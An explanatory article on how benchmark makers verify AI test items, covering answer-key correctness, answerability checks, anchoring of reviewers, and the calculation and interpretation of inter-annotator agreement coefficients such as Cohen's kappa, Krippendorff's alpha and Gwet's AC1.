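# Human verification of AI benchmarks: annotator agreement, answerability checks and what they establish

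## What human checkers are asked to confirm

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Its makers usually report that people checked the questions, could answer them and agreed on the answers. They cite this checking, called human verification, when someone asks whether a score can be trusted. How well it supports that trust depends on what the checkers had to confirm, which varies a good deal between benchmarks.

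### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark's basic unit is the item, a question or task together with the means of grading it. Every item has an answer key (also called a "gold label"), which is the answer the benchmark treats as correct. A grader checks whether a response is right. The grader may be a line of code that compares two letters for a multiple-choice question, a set of software tests for a programming task, or a person or another AI model for an essay. A metric then combines the results into a score, usually the percentage of items the system got right.

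Raji, Bender and colleagues add in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) that the data and metric must represent some task or set of abilities, and that a community of researchers must adopt them as a shared way of comparing methods. Most readers care about the ability, which is the only part of a benchmark that can't be downloaded. For GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school mathematics problems, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) lists the ability as multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task as writing short answers to word problems, and the metric as exact match, which gives credit only when the answer is the same as the key.

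Anyone who doubts an answer in GSM8K can redo the arithmetic, but many other benchmarks can't be checked by calculation. Whether one sentence implies another, or whether a document is relevant to a query, depends on how competent people understand language, so benchmark makers ask competent people. This is true even when grading is automatic, because somebody set the answer key before any model saw the item. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmarks as "only as good as their annotations", where an annotation is the label that a person, or sometimes a program, attaches to an item. Human judgements are also used to check automated scoring. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, advises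 evaluators to validate such scoring against them on a representative sample.

The practice comes from information retrieval, the field behind search engines. Researchers there compare systems on a test collection, which consists of documents, queries and a list of human judgements about which documents are relevant to which query (Sanderson, 2010, *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*). For Cranfield II, one of the best-known early collections, Cyril Cleverdon took around 200 recent research papers and asked their authors to write down the question each paper addressed and to rate its references for relevance to that question. Students then compared all 1,400 documents with every question and sent any further candidates to the authors, who made the final judgement.

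An earlier test gave Cleverdon a reason to centralise the judgements. In that test, which Gull reported in 1956, two rival groups searched 15,000 documents for material on the same 98 requests, and each group judged relevance for itself. Saracevic (2008) reports in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* that the groups tried to reconcile their lists, still agreed on only 30.9 percent, and abandoned the test. According to Saracevic, the field concluded that it should never use more than one judge. Using a single judge removes recorded disagreement but does not make that judge's decisions correct.

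Later studies supported the method more than one might expect. Lesk and Salton found in 1968 that a second set of judges agreed with the original ones only about 30 percent of the time, but three search techniques ranked in the same order whichever judgements they used. Cleverdon got a similar result in 1970 with 19 indexing languages. Harter, a critic of such tests quoted by Saracevic, dismissed these studies for leaving out real users and pointed out that different judgements are still likely to change the scores. Both sides can be right, because inconsistent labels may be good enough to show which of two systems is better but not to measure how good either one is.

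Language researchers later needed far more human labels. From the mid-1980s, competitors in speech recognition and machine translation research routinely shared public training data, and a referee scored and ranked their entries. Experimenters who used to see results twice a year could now test a new idea every hour, according to an account cited by Raji and colleagues. Expert labelling was slow and expensive by comparison. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, paid non-experts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and found high agreement with existing expert labels on five tasks, including judging the similarity of words and recognising emotion in text. Most fluent speakers can make these judgements, so the result gives no reason to expect similar agreement from a crowd answering virology questions.

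### Four claims behind one label

When the makers of a benchmark call it "human-verified", they may be making any of these claims:

- The answer key is correct.
- The item is answerable: it has a correct answer, and someone can reach that answer from the information supplied and the knowledge assumed.
- Independent people agree on the answer.
- A high score shows the capability that the benchmark is named after.

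An invented item for a test of reading comprehension shows how far apart these are.

> The ferry left Aldham at 9:40 and docked on the island at 12:10 by the harbour clock. Clocks on the island run one hour ahead of clocks in Aldham.
>
> How many minutes did the crossing take?

The key is 90, since the ferry docked at 11:10 by Aldham time.

Suppose first that an editor cuts the second sentence to save space. The key is still correct, since the crossing did take 90 minutes, and the writer, who knows the island, will confirm it. But the item is now unanswerable, because no reader can work out 90 from the remaining text. A sensible reader will subtract the two times and answer 150.

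Restoring the sentence about the clocks makes the item answerable again for anyone who reads to the end. But if five annotators each earn a few cents per item, two of them may well skip that sentence and answer 150. They would then disagree with the other three even though the item has no fault.

Finally, suppose the same five people have unlimited time and all answer 90, and that there are 500 items of this kind, each checked just as carefully. If every passage contains two clock times and a journey to a place one hour ahead, a very short program can score 100 percent by subtracting the earlier time from the later one and taking off 60 minutes. The program would get a perfect reading comprehension score without being able to read, even though the keys are correct, the items are answerable and the annotators all agree.

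Confirming one claim in the list does not necessarily confirm the others. Annotators can agree on a key that is wrong. If the writer of the ferry item and all five annotators overlook the second sentence, the key will be 150, everybody will confirm it, and the item will enter the benchmark with a label error, the usual term for a wrong key. Agreement is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the annotators would not all make the same mistake, and people with the same training or the same hourly target quite possibly would.

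In psychological testing, reliability is the consistency of a measurement when someone repeats it or when someone else makes it. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high is reliable, and so are five annotators who all give the same wrong answer.

A construct is the ability or trait that a test is said to measure, such as reasoning or reading comprehension. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes it as theoretical and unobservable, meaning researchers have to infer it from performance. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that benchmarks differ from rulers and scales because an abstract construct has no definite metric and a benchmark measures it only indirectly.

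Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting scores as measures of what they are meant to measure. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl formalized the idea in 1955 for tests of attributes such as personality. Construct validity depends on how the scores are interpreted, so the same benchmark can have high validity under a modest interpretation but low validity under a more ambitious one.

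Human annotators tested GSM8K before its release, and Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions. They are more cautious when readers interpret the result as a measure of "logical reasoning". The items and answer keys are the same under both interpretations, so further checking of the keys could not decide between them. Gevers and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey of benchmark flaws. They place bad annotations under internal validity (whether results come from the thing under study or from some confounding factor) and discuss whether the task and metric capture the intended phenomenon under a separate heading.

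A claim about capability needs correct answer keys. If a third of a benchmark's keys were wrong, nobody could defend its scores as a measure of reading or of anything else. Correct keys are not enough, though, because the 500 ferry items have them and the claim about reading still fails.

### Checking items and testing people

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on a benchmark under stated conditions. People work through the items in both verification and baselining, but a mismatch with the answer key casts doubt on the item in verification, whereas in a baseline the key is taken as correct and the mismatch lowers the person's score. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, a developer who reports a baseline states how many people took part, how the developer recruited them and how their test differed from the one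 the AI took. These details describe the people and their test conditions, and don't show whether the keys are right.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, reports both verification and an expert baseline for one set of questions. PhD-level virologists, some of them still doctoral candidates, wrote and peer-reviewed 322 questions about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong. When 36 virology experts took the test, their mean accuracy was 22.1 percent. The score is low partly because grading is strict. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and a response earns credit only if it selects every true one and no false one. Even so, "expert-reviewed" does not mean here that experts can usually answer the questions. A low baseline could result from hard questions with correct answer keys or from questions with faulty keys, so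 only the peer review supports the correctness of the keys.

These details matter because laboratories now use benchmark results when they decide how to release a model. For the virology questions, OpenAI set an indicative threshold for dangerous capability at 31 percent, roughly the score of an 80th-percentile expert. GPT-6 Astra scored about 56 percent. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to be cautious, and on that basis the model passed the thresholds on three of four such tests. On the fourth, which has 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored 45 percent, below the threshold of 54. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biological and chemical capability, a level that requires additional safeguards.

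That last gap amounts to about nine questions. Harter's old complaint applies here because a comparison with a fixed threshold depends on the score itself, not just on how systems rank. Nine faulty answer keys could in principle account for the whole difference, though they would probably also have lowered the scores of the 19 scientists whose results set the threshold.

Other institutions rely on evaluations in similar ways. Anthropic (2023) introduced a Responsible Scaling Policy, which came to require stronger safeguards once a model reached certain capability thresholds. In February 2026 the company wrote that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached the threshold for doing AI research, and that this took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expects evaluation reports to inform decisions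 about buying and deploying AI. Its January 2026 call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for making evaluations valid as "only beginning to emerge".

In the biological case, a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of capability. OpenAI wants to know whether the model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. The company hypothesises that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice, and it uses troubleshooting questions as a proxy for that skill. The virologists who reviewed the items could judge whether the answer keys were right, but their review could not show whether a model that answers well would get a novice through an actual experiment. OpenAI looks to laboratory uplift studies for that evidence. These studies measure how much better people perform with the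 model's help than without it, and OpenAI says the results may yet change its conclusion.

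## How checkers test whether a question can be answered

Benchmark makers who want to show that their answer keys are correct and their questions answerable usually ask someone other than the writer to check each question. Four kinds of check are common, and many benchmarks combine them.

| Check | What the checker sees | What the checker records | Faults it tends to reveal | Faults it tends to miss |
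|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-answering | The item without its answer key | An answer, sometimes with a source | Wrong keys, second readings, missing information | Mistakes that the writer and the checker share |
| Key-visible review | The item and its key, often with the writer's explanation | Whether the key is right | Slips in calculation, keys that contradict their source | Other good answers that never occur to the reviewer |
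| Rating for clarity and sufficiency | The item, with or without its key | A yes or no, or a score | Vague wording, answers that will change over time | Wrong keys, and ambiguity that the rater doesn't notice |
| Timed solving | The item, under a time limit or a clock, with or without web access | An answer and the minutes spent | Items that take too long, answers that anyone can look up | Whether a failure comes from a hard item or a faulty one |

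### Blind re-answering

In blind re-answering, the checker answers the item without seeing the key, and the makers then compare the two answers. If the ferry question lacks its sentence about the clocks, most checkers will answer 150 instead of 90, and the makers can trace the mismatch to the missing sentence. But a checker who lives on the island may answer 90 anyway because they already know about the clocks, and the item will pass although almost nobody else could solve it.

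*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One annotator wrote each question and its answer and linked to a web page that supported the answer. The annotator also looked at answers from four OpenAI models and could keep the question only if at least one of them was wrong. This rule makes the later checks more important, because a model will appear to fail whenever the annotator's answer is wrong.

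A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first annotator's answer. The second annotator also said whether the question had a single, indisputable answer and whether that answer would stay the same over time. OpenAI kept the question only if the two annotators' answers matched and the second annotator judged that it met both conditions. It also dropped questions whose sources all came from one website.

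Once the set was complete, a third annotator answered 1,000 questions that OpenAI had picked at random. A grader built on ChatGPT marked 944 of the answers correct, and Wei and colleagues examined the other 56 by hand:

- 15 were right, and the grader had misjudged them.
- 7 were incomplete, such as a year where the question asked for a month and year.
- 6 contradicted the source that the annotator had cited.
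- 28 revealed a real problem with the question or its key.

The last group is the basis for the estimate that about 3 percent of SimpleQA is faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that didn't make clear whether the distance between cities meant driving or flying distance. For others, reputable sources disagreed, as history.com and Wikipedia do on the date Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. A few had more than one correct answer, such as one about when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition, since it was there in both 2014 and 2015.

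The estimate covers only the faults that made the third annotator disagree. If all three annotators read the same mistaken page, they will agree and the fault won't be counted. That could happen fairly easily, because Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 of the questions.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a later, cleaned version of SimpleQA, produced at Google. At one stage, Haas and colleagues compared the sources for 1,218 of the questions and removed 145, of which 101 were ambiguous or had sources that supported different answers, and 44 were numerical questions whose sources gave values too far from the key. This share (12 percent) is probably higher than in SimpleQA as a whole, because they had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and models sometimes get a question wrong because its key is faulty. But even if none of the other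 3,108 questions had such a fault, the 145 would be 3.4 percent of the full set.

They also found 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. A checker who sees one question at a time has no reason to object to any of them.

Two blind checkers reviewed each of the 466 questions in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The questions have short answers that take several steps to find. One asks how far the butterfat content of a pictured pint of ice cream is above or below the US federal standard, as reported by Wikipedia in 2020. The question gives the year because the page may change, and the right answer could change with it. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) say in *GAIA* that question writers rarely notice such ambiguities.

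Each checker answered without seeing the key, then recorded whether the answer matched it and, if not, why. Mialon and colleagues counted a question as valid if both checkers matched the key, or if one matched and the other had simply made a mistake. Of 623 new questions, 68 percent were valid as written, with 75 percent valid at the easiest of three levels and 47 percent at the hardest. In the rest, the check found problems that the writers had overlooked, and the team repaired or removed those questions.

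The same exercise produced GAIA's human score of 92 percent, the share of the checkers' answers to valid questions that were correct. The score could not have fallen below 50 percent, because a question counted as valid only if at least one of its two checkers matched the key. At 92 percent, one of the two checkers got the answer wrong on about one valid question in six. Each time, somebody had to decide that the checker was at fault rather than the question. Whoever decides this can see the key, and may more readily accept that the checker made a mistake than that the question can be read in a second way.

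Blind re-answering also needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) introduces IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about rules from India's securities regulator and central bank. One specialist wrote the questions and answer keys. A second annotator then answered 180 of the questions using only the passage and the question, in three rounds of 60, with extra weight on the harder items. Pall compared these answers with the keys using the same string-matching program that scores the AI models, and found 86.1 percent agreement.

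The program was stricter than a human reader would be. It reported eight mismatches among the 44 numerical questions, but Pall read them and found that all eight were the same answer in another form, with a different currency symbol, for example, or with the working included. Counting these eight as matches raises overall agreement to 90.6 percent.

On 35 questions about whether two passages contradict each other, Pall also reports 80.0 percent agreement and a Cohen's kappa of 0.712, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance. When two people agree on 80 percent of their yes-or-no labels, kappa cannot exceed about 0.62, so the two figures must describe different things. Perhaps the program compared the whole answers, which included a sentence of explanation, while kappa was calculated from only the yes-or-no labels.

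### Reviewing with the answer in view

Blind re-answering is slow. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each GAIA question took two hours of annotators' time, including both checks and any repairs. Blind re-answering also works badly when few people can answer the questions. On the virology questions that OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, experts averaged 22.1 percent, so an expert's blind answer would probably differ from the answer key whether or not the key was right. Checking is easier for a reviewer who can read the key and its reasoning, because following a solution usually takes less skill than finding one.

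The drawback is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a value they have already seen. Suppose the answer key for the full ferry passage is 150, which is wrong. A reviewer who subtracts one time from the other also gets 150, and so has no reason to read the passage again.

In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) measured this effect in five MIT students who had two months of training and several more of practice in labelling the grammar of sentences. The students labelled each word's part of speech and its grammatical link to another word. For each of 360 sentences, one student wrote the labels from scratch and a second reviewed them, while two others each reviewed labels from a different parsing program. Reviewers corrected any labels they disagreed with, without knowing whether a person or a program had supplied them. This produced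 three answer keys per sentence, one based on a person's labels and two on programs' labels.

Both programs got about 82 percent of the grammatical links right when scored against the key that started from a person's work, but 89 and 88 percent when scored against the keys that started from their own output. The fifth student then compared the keys wherever they differed, without knowing which was which, and preferred the one that started from a person's work in 57 to 64 percent of cases, depending on the program and the type of label. The reviewers had evidently approved some of the programs' errors. The experiment may even understate the problem, because the reviewer of the person-based key could also see the first student's labels.

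Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*) ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowd workers sorted quotations from community conversations by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five workers labelled each quotation. In the main experiment, a majority chose 40 percent of GPT-4's suggested labels when the workers could not see the suggestions, and 81 to 87 percent when they could. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8 percent to as much as 38 percent. GPT-4 therefore looked like a much better annotator when it was scored against workers who had seen its suggestions. Its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong labels and missed ones, was 0.79 against their labels and 0.47 against those of unaided workers.

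If a benchmark reports high agreement among reviewers who all saw the same answer key before giving a verdict, some of that agreement may come from the key. A second or third reviewer therefore adds less evidence than an independent one would.

Neither experiment tested people checking a sum or looking up a date, and a plainly wrong sum should be easier to resist than a debatable theme. Schroeder and colleagues also leave open whether experts would be less easily swayed than crowd workers. Anchoring is probably most harmful when the key is a reasonable answer but not the only one, because the reviewer then finds nothing wrong with it. One remedy is to show reviewers the key only after they have answered the question themselves, as GAIA did and as GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, does with its expert reviewers.

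### Ratings, time limits and web access

Two checkers can give the same answer to an ambiguous question. Wei and colleagues give the example of asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met. Two checkers might both say "Chicago", although "the law firm Sidley & Austin" would be just as good an answer. Comparing their answers would not reveal the ambiguity, so it helps to ask them whether the question has only one answer. Similarly, reviewers of programming benchmarks rate whether a task description gives enough information to write code that will pass the tests.

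This kind of rating catches an ambiguous question only if the rater thinks of the other reading. OpenAI dropped every SimpleQA question that received a "no" from the second annotator, so all 28 faulty questions that the third annotator exposed had passed the second annotator's ratings. Raters who think of the Nixon or Lennon problem will report it, but most people stop looking once they find an answer on a respectable website.

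Mialon and colleagues admit that some GAIA questions seem unnatural because of the detail added to remove ambiguity. A real user would ask something vaguer, and a good assistant would then cite its sources or choose the most trustworthy one. GAIA leaves that skill out because it is hard to grade.

Timing checkers as they answer questions shows how much work the questions require. GAIA's checkers, who could use the web, took an average of 6.8 minutes on the easiest questions and 17.7 on the hardest. If a checker runs out of time, however, the benchmark's makers learn little, because the question could be either hard or faulty.

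If a checker with web access answers a question correctly, public sources contain the answer. If the checker had no web access, the supplied text and their own knowledge must have been enough. GPQA gives skilled non-experts web access for a different reason, to check that they can't easily find the answer by searching.

Problems arise when the checker has more information than the model will have. SimpleQA's annotators searched the web, but Haas and colleagues intend their version for models without search. The annotators' agreement shows that a footballer's full name or a town's founding date is documented, but not that anyone could be expected to remember it. This is acceptable in a test of memory. SimpleQA also records "not attempted" separately from "incorrect", so a model can decline to answer without being marked wrong.

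In a reading test, the same mismatch is a fault. If a checker can open the passage's source document and finds the sentence that an editor cut, the item will pass even though the model cannot reach the answer. Pall avoided this by giving the second annotator the same passage and question that the models received. A checker's expertise can have a similar effect to web access, as with the islander who already knows about the clocks, and it is harder to remove.

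### Questions that have no answer

Some benchmarks deliberately include unanswerable questions to test whether a system will decline to answer. The correct response to these questions is "no answer", and the checker has to confirm that nothing in the text supports an answer.

The best-known early example is SQuAD 2.0. In the first version of SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, every question had an answer in the accompanying paragraph, so a system could do well by choosing the words that seemed most related to the question. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, added 53,775 unanswerable questions that crowd workers had written to look answerable. Each question had to fit the topic, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling and, soon afterwards, the Bald Eagle Protection Act. The question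 is what the 1937 treaty was called, which the paragraph doesn't say, but a careless reader may pick the Act.

To check the development and test sets, Rajpurkar and colleagues gave other crowd workers a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. The workers either highlighted an answer in the paragraph or marked the question as unanswerable. They had about a minute per question and could see the whole article, though each question concerned a single paragraph. The researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority answer, counting ties as answerable. The resulting human score was 89.5 on a version of F1 that gives partial credit for overlapping words.

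Rajpurkar and colleagues also read 100 of the questions marked unanswerable and found that seven had answers. If that sample is typical, about 400 of the 5,945 questions marked unanswerable in the development set are wrongly marked that way. For both people and models, about half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions were the decoy that the question's writer had in mind. A decoy that makes a question harder for a model also makes it harder for a person to verify, especially in one minute.

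The best system in 2018 scored 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0. By 2019 another had reached 83, according to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021). *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites Yatskar's finding that the benchmark's unanswerable questions are generally easy to detect. Many contain a false premise or a jumble of names from the passage. "No answer" can be the correct label for such a question even though a system needs little reading skill to arrive at it.

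### Missing and insufficient evidence

Fact-checking benchmarks have a similar difficulty with the label "not enough information". In SciFact, a system reads a scientific claim and some evidence, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) point out in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* that "neither" covers two different situations.

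For the claim that a ferry crossing lasted 90 minutes, relevant evidence is missing if the evidence field is blank or contains a passage about beekeeping. The evidence is relevant but insufficient if it gives the departure and arrival times but not the difference between the clocks at the two ports. "Not enough information" is the right label in both cases. However, a system can recognise a blank field without understanding the claim, while to recognise insufficient evidence it must work out what else a reader would need to know.

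Qiu and colleagues tested whether a language model trained to recognise missing evidence could also recognise insufficient evidence. They trained the model on examples in which a fixed placeholder replaced the evidence. In a test, it identified every item with the placeholder but none of 54 items with related but insufficient evidence, usually labelling those claims as supported. Two other models of the same general type showed the same pattern on automatically selected items.

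The experiment needed reliable examples of insufficient evidence. A program can find passages that share many words with a claim, or take sentences from a paper that SciFact cites for that claim, but some of these will happen to support or contradict it. Two annotators therefore checked 250 candidate items independently. Their worksheets left out the existing labels, any model's predictions and how each item was made. They gave each item one of five verdicts: insufficient evidence, supports the claim, contradicts the claim, ambiguous or unusable.

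The two annotators gave the same verdict on 236 of 250 items (94.4 percent). Cohen's kappa was lower, at 0.732, because both annotators judged the evidence insufficient for most items and would often have agreed by chance. After discussing the 14 disagreements, they accepted 223 items (89.2 percent) as insufficient. Of the 27 rejected items, 14 had evidence that supported the claim and 13 had evidence that refuted it. Without the check, these items, about one in nine, would have had the wrong answer key.

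The annotators agreed much less on why the evidence was insufficient, for instance whether it shared only a broad topic with the claim or settled only part of the claim. On the 215 items that both had independently called insufficient, they chose the same reason 54.9 percent of the time (kappa 0.363). Most of these disagreements did not change whether an item counted as a hard case, on which the annotators agreed 93.0 percent of the time. The labels can therefore support a score for recognising insufficient evidence, but a separate score for each kind of insufficiency would depend on distinctions that the annotators often drew differently.

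Clearer definitions might help. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), annotators sorted unanswerable search questions by the reason they had no answer, and at first agreed on roughly 70 percent. After they reviewed 100 examples together to clear up common confusions, agreement on new questions rose above 90 percent. Such discussion teaches annotators to apply the categories in the same way, though they could also learn to make the same mistake.

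## How agreement between annotators is calculated

The SciFact annotators had 94.4 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.732 on the same judgments. Many benchmark papers give only one of these figures, and how good the agreement looks depends heavily on which one they report.

### Raw agreement and the correction for chance

Raw agreement is the number of items on which two annotators gave the same judgment, divided by the total number of items. It is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies, because annotators agree by chance more often in some tasks than in others. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, explain that chance agreement depends on the number of labels and how common each label is. Annotators who choose at random agree half the time with two labels but only a third of the time with three. If two annotators each give one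 label to a random 95 percent of items and a second label to the other 5 percent, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, of items, so a raw agreement of 90 percent would be slightly worse than chance.

Most agreement statistics correct for this with the same formula:

> coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the same agreement as expected by chance, and a negative number means less than that.

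Annotators are always likely to agree on some items by chance, so a coefficient that corrects for chance is lower than raw agreement unless the annotators agree on everything. If a paper reports a coefficient higher than its raw agreement, the two figures probably come from different judgments, or one of them gives partial credit for near misses.

### The main coefficients

The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate Pₑ, which nobody can observe.

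**Cohen's kappa**, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures agreement between two annotators when the labels have no natural order. It estimates chance agreement, Pₑ, from how often each annotator uses each label. If one annotator marks a share *a* of the items valid and the other marks a share *b*, then Pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). With more than two labels, Pₑ is the sum of one such product for each label.

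**Fleiss' kappa** (1971) measures agreement when every item has the same number of judgments. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi, which pools all annotators' labels instead of treating each annotator's labels separately. Agreement on an item is the share of pairs of judgments that match. If three of five annotators answer 90 to the ferry question and two answer 150, three of the ten pairs agree on 90 and one agrees on 150, so agreement is 4/10, or 0.4. Pₒ is the average agreement over all items. Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all judgments. The formula doesn't depend on who gave which label, so different people can judge different items.

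In practice, pooling makes little difference. In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, two annotators agree on 70 of 100 items, and Cohen's kappa is 0.348 while Scott's pi is 0.341. They recommend a pooled coefficient for judging whether a procedure would work with other annotators. They argue that Cohen's kappa is a better guide to how far to trust the labels on which these particular annotators agree. For example, a recommendation to buy a stock is more trustworthy when it comes from both a habitual optimist and a habitual pessimist than when it comes from two optimists.

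**Krippendorff's alpha** can handle any number of annotators, missing judgments and labels that are closer together or further apart. Its formula uses disagreement:

> alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two judgments of the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between two judgments drawn from the whole collection. For unordered labels, the distance is 0 if the two labels match and 1 if they don't, which makes alpha almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. For numerical ratings, it is usually the squared difference, so a 0 against a 3 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. The choice of distance can change the result considerably, so an alpha is hard to interpret if the distance isn't reported.

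Gwet (2008) proposed **AC1**, the newest of these measures, in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* for cases in which one label is very common. Gwet assumes that annotators guess on only some of the items, so chance can explain only some of their agreement. With two labels, Gwet uses 4p(1 − p) to estimate how often someone guessed, where *p* is the share of all judgments that use one of the labels. This estimate is highest when the labels split evenly. A guess produces agreement half the time, so Pₑ = 2p(1 − p). With *q* labels, Pₑ is the sum of p(1 − p) over the labels, divided by q − 1.

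### A worked example

Suppose two reviewers each mark 100 benchmark items as valid or invalid. They agree that 90 items are valid and 2 are invalid. They disagree on the other 8, of which each reviewer marks 4 as valid. Raw agreement is (90 + 2)/100, or 0.92.

Each reviewer marked 94 items valid and 6 invalid. For Cohen's kappa, the expected agreement is therefore 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872, and

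> kappa = (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0328 / 0.1128 = 0.29

For AC1, the expected agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.1128, and

> AC1 = (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128) = 0.8072 / 0.8872 = 0.91

The same judgments give a kappa of 0.29 and an AC1 of 0.91 because the two coefficients estimate the agreement expected by chance differently. When there are two labels and both reviewers use each label at the same rate, AC1's estimate equals 1 minus kappa's, so the coefficients are furthest apart when nearly every item gets the same label.

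Suppose the reviewers check another batch in which about half the items are bad. They again disagree on 8 items, but this time they agree that 46 are valid and 46 are invalid.

| | Mostly valid batch | Evenly split batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both say valid | 90 | 46 |
| Only reviewer A says valid | 4 | 4 |
| Only reviewer B says valid | 4 | 4 |
| Both say invalid | 2 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.92 |
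| Chance agreement for kappa | 0.887 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 0.113 | 0.50 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

### Why kappa falls when nearly all items are good

In the mostly valid batch, two reviewers who each approved a random 94 percent of items would agree 88.7 percent of the time. Agreement can exceed that chance level by at most 11.3 percentage points, so each disagreement removes a large share of the possible improvement over chance.

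According to Artstein and Poesio, when one label is rare and both reviewers use it equally often, kappa is roughly the share of one reviewer's rare labels that the other also gave. Here each reviewer marked 6 items invalid and they agreed on 2 of them, so the share is 2/6, or 0.33, close to the exact kappa of 0.29. The 90 items that both approved have almost no effect on kappa.

Statisticians disagree about whether this low value is a defect. Artstein and Poesio think it is justified because reliability implies that annotators can distinguish between the categories. When one category is very common, even people who hardly look at the items can agree often, so the test is whether they agree on the rare cases.

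Gwet thinks kappa and pi are misleading here. In Gwet's example, two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not. Both say "yes" to 118 people, and they disagree on the other 7. Raw agreement is 94.4 percent, but Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers the opposite of what intuition suggests. However, one rater says "no" to two people and the other to five, with no overlap. The purpose of checking a benchmark is to find faulty questions, and if "no" meant "faulty", these raters would not have agreed on a single one.

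Gwet's better argument assumes that each reviewer judges 95.8 percent of items correctly, whether the items are sound or faulty, and that the two make their mistakes independently. If 50 of 100 items are faulty, the expected counts match those of the evenly split batch, and kappa is 0.84. If only 2 are faulty, the counts match those of the mostly valid batch, and kappa is 0.29. The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, so a low kappa does not prove that they were careless.

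It does show, though, that most of their invalid verdicts in the mostly valid batch are wrong. Each reviewer marks 6 items in that batch invalid, and on average only about 2 of them are faulty. Deleting every item that either reviewer marked invalid would remove mostly good questions.

To test AC1, Gwet simulated raters classifying items, 95 percent of which were in one category. Kappa came out 32 to 60 percent below the true reliability, while AC1 was never more than about 2 percent below it. But the simulated raters were always right unless they guessed, and when they guessed they chose either label with equal probability. Real reviewers who are unsure or in a hurry probably approve the item.

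AC1 can be very high for reviewers who approve almost everything, even if they haven't read the items. If two reviewers each approve a random 94 percent of the items without reading any, their expected raw agreement is 0.887 and their kappa is about 0, but their AC1 is about 0.87. The reviewers in the worked example, who did find two faults in common, scored only 0.91. A high AC1 is therefore weak evidence that anybody looked for faults in a benchmark's items. Benchmark makers could avoid most of the argument over which coefficient to use by publishing the four counts.

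### Labels for kappa values

Many papers describe their kappa in words, usually from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.2 | Slight |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Fair |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Moderate |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Substantial |
| 0.8 to 1 | Perfect, or "almost perfect" |

Landis and Koch called these divisions arbitrary. They did not derive them from the number of wrong labels that a given kappa implies, and could not have, because in the worked example the same two reviewers, with the same skill, get "fair" on one batch and "almost perfect" on the other. If a paper applied the scale to AC1, the reviewers who read nothing would also get "almost perfect".

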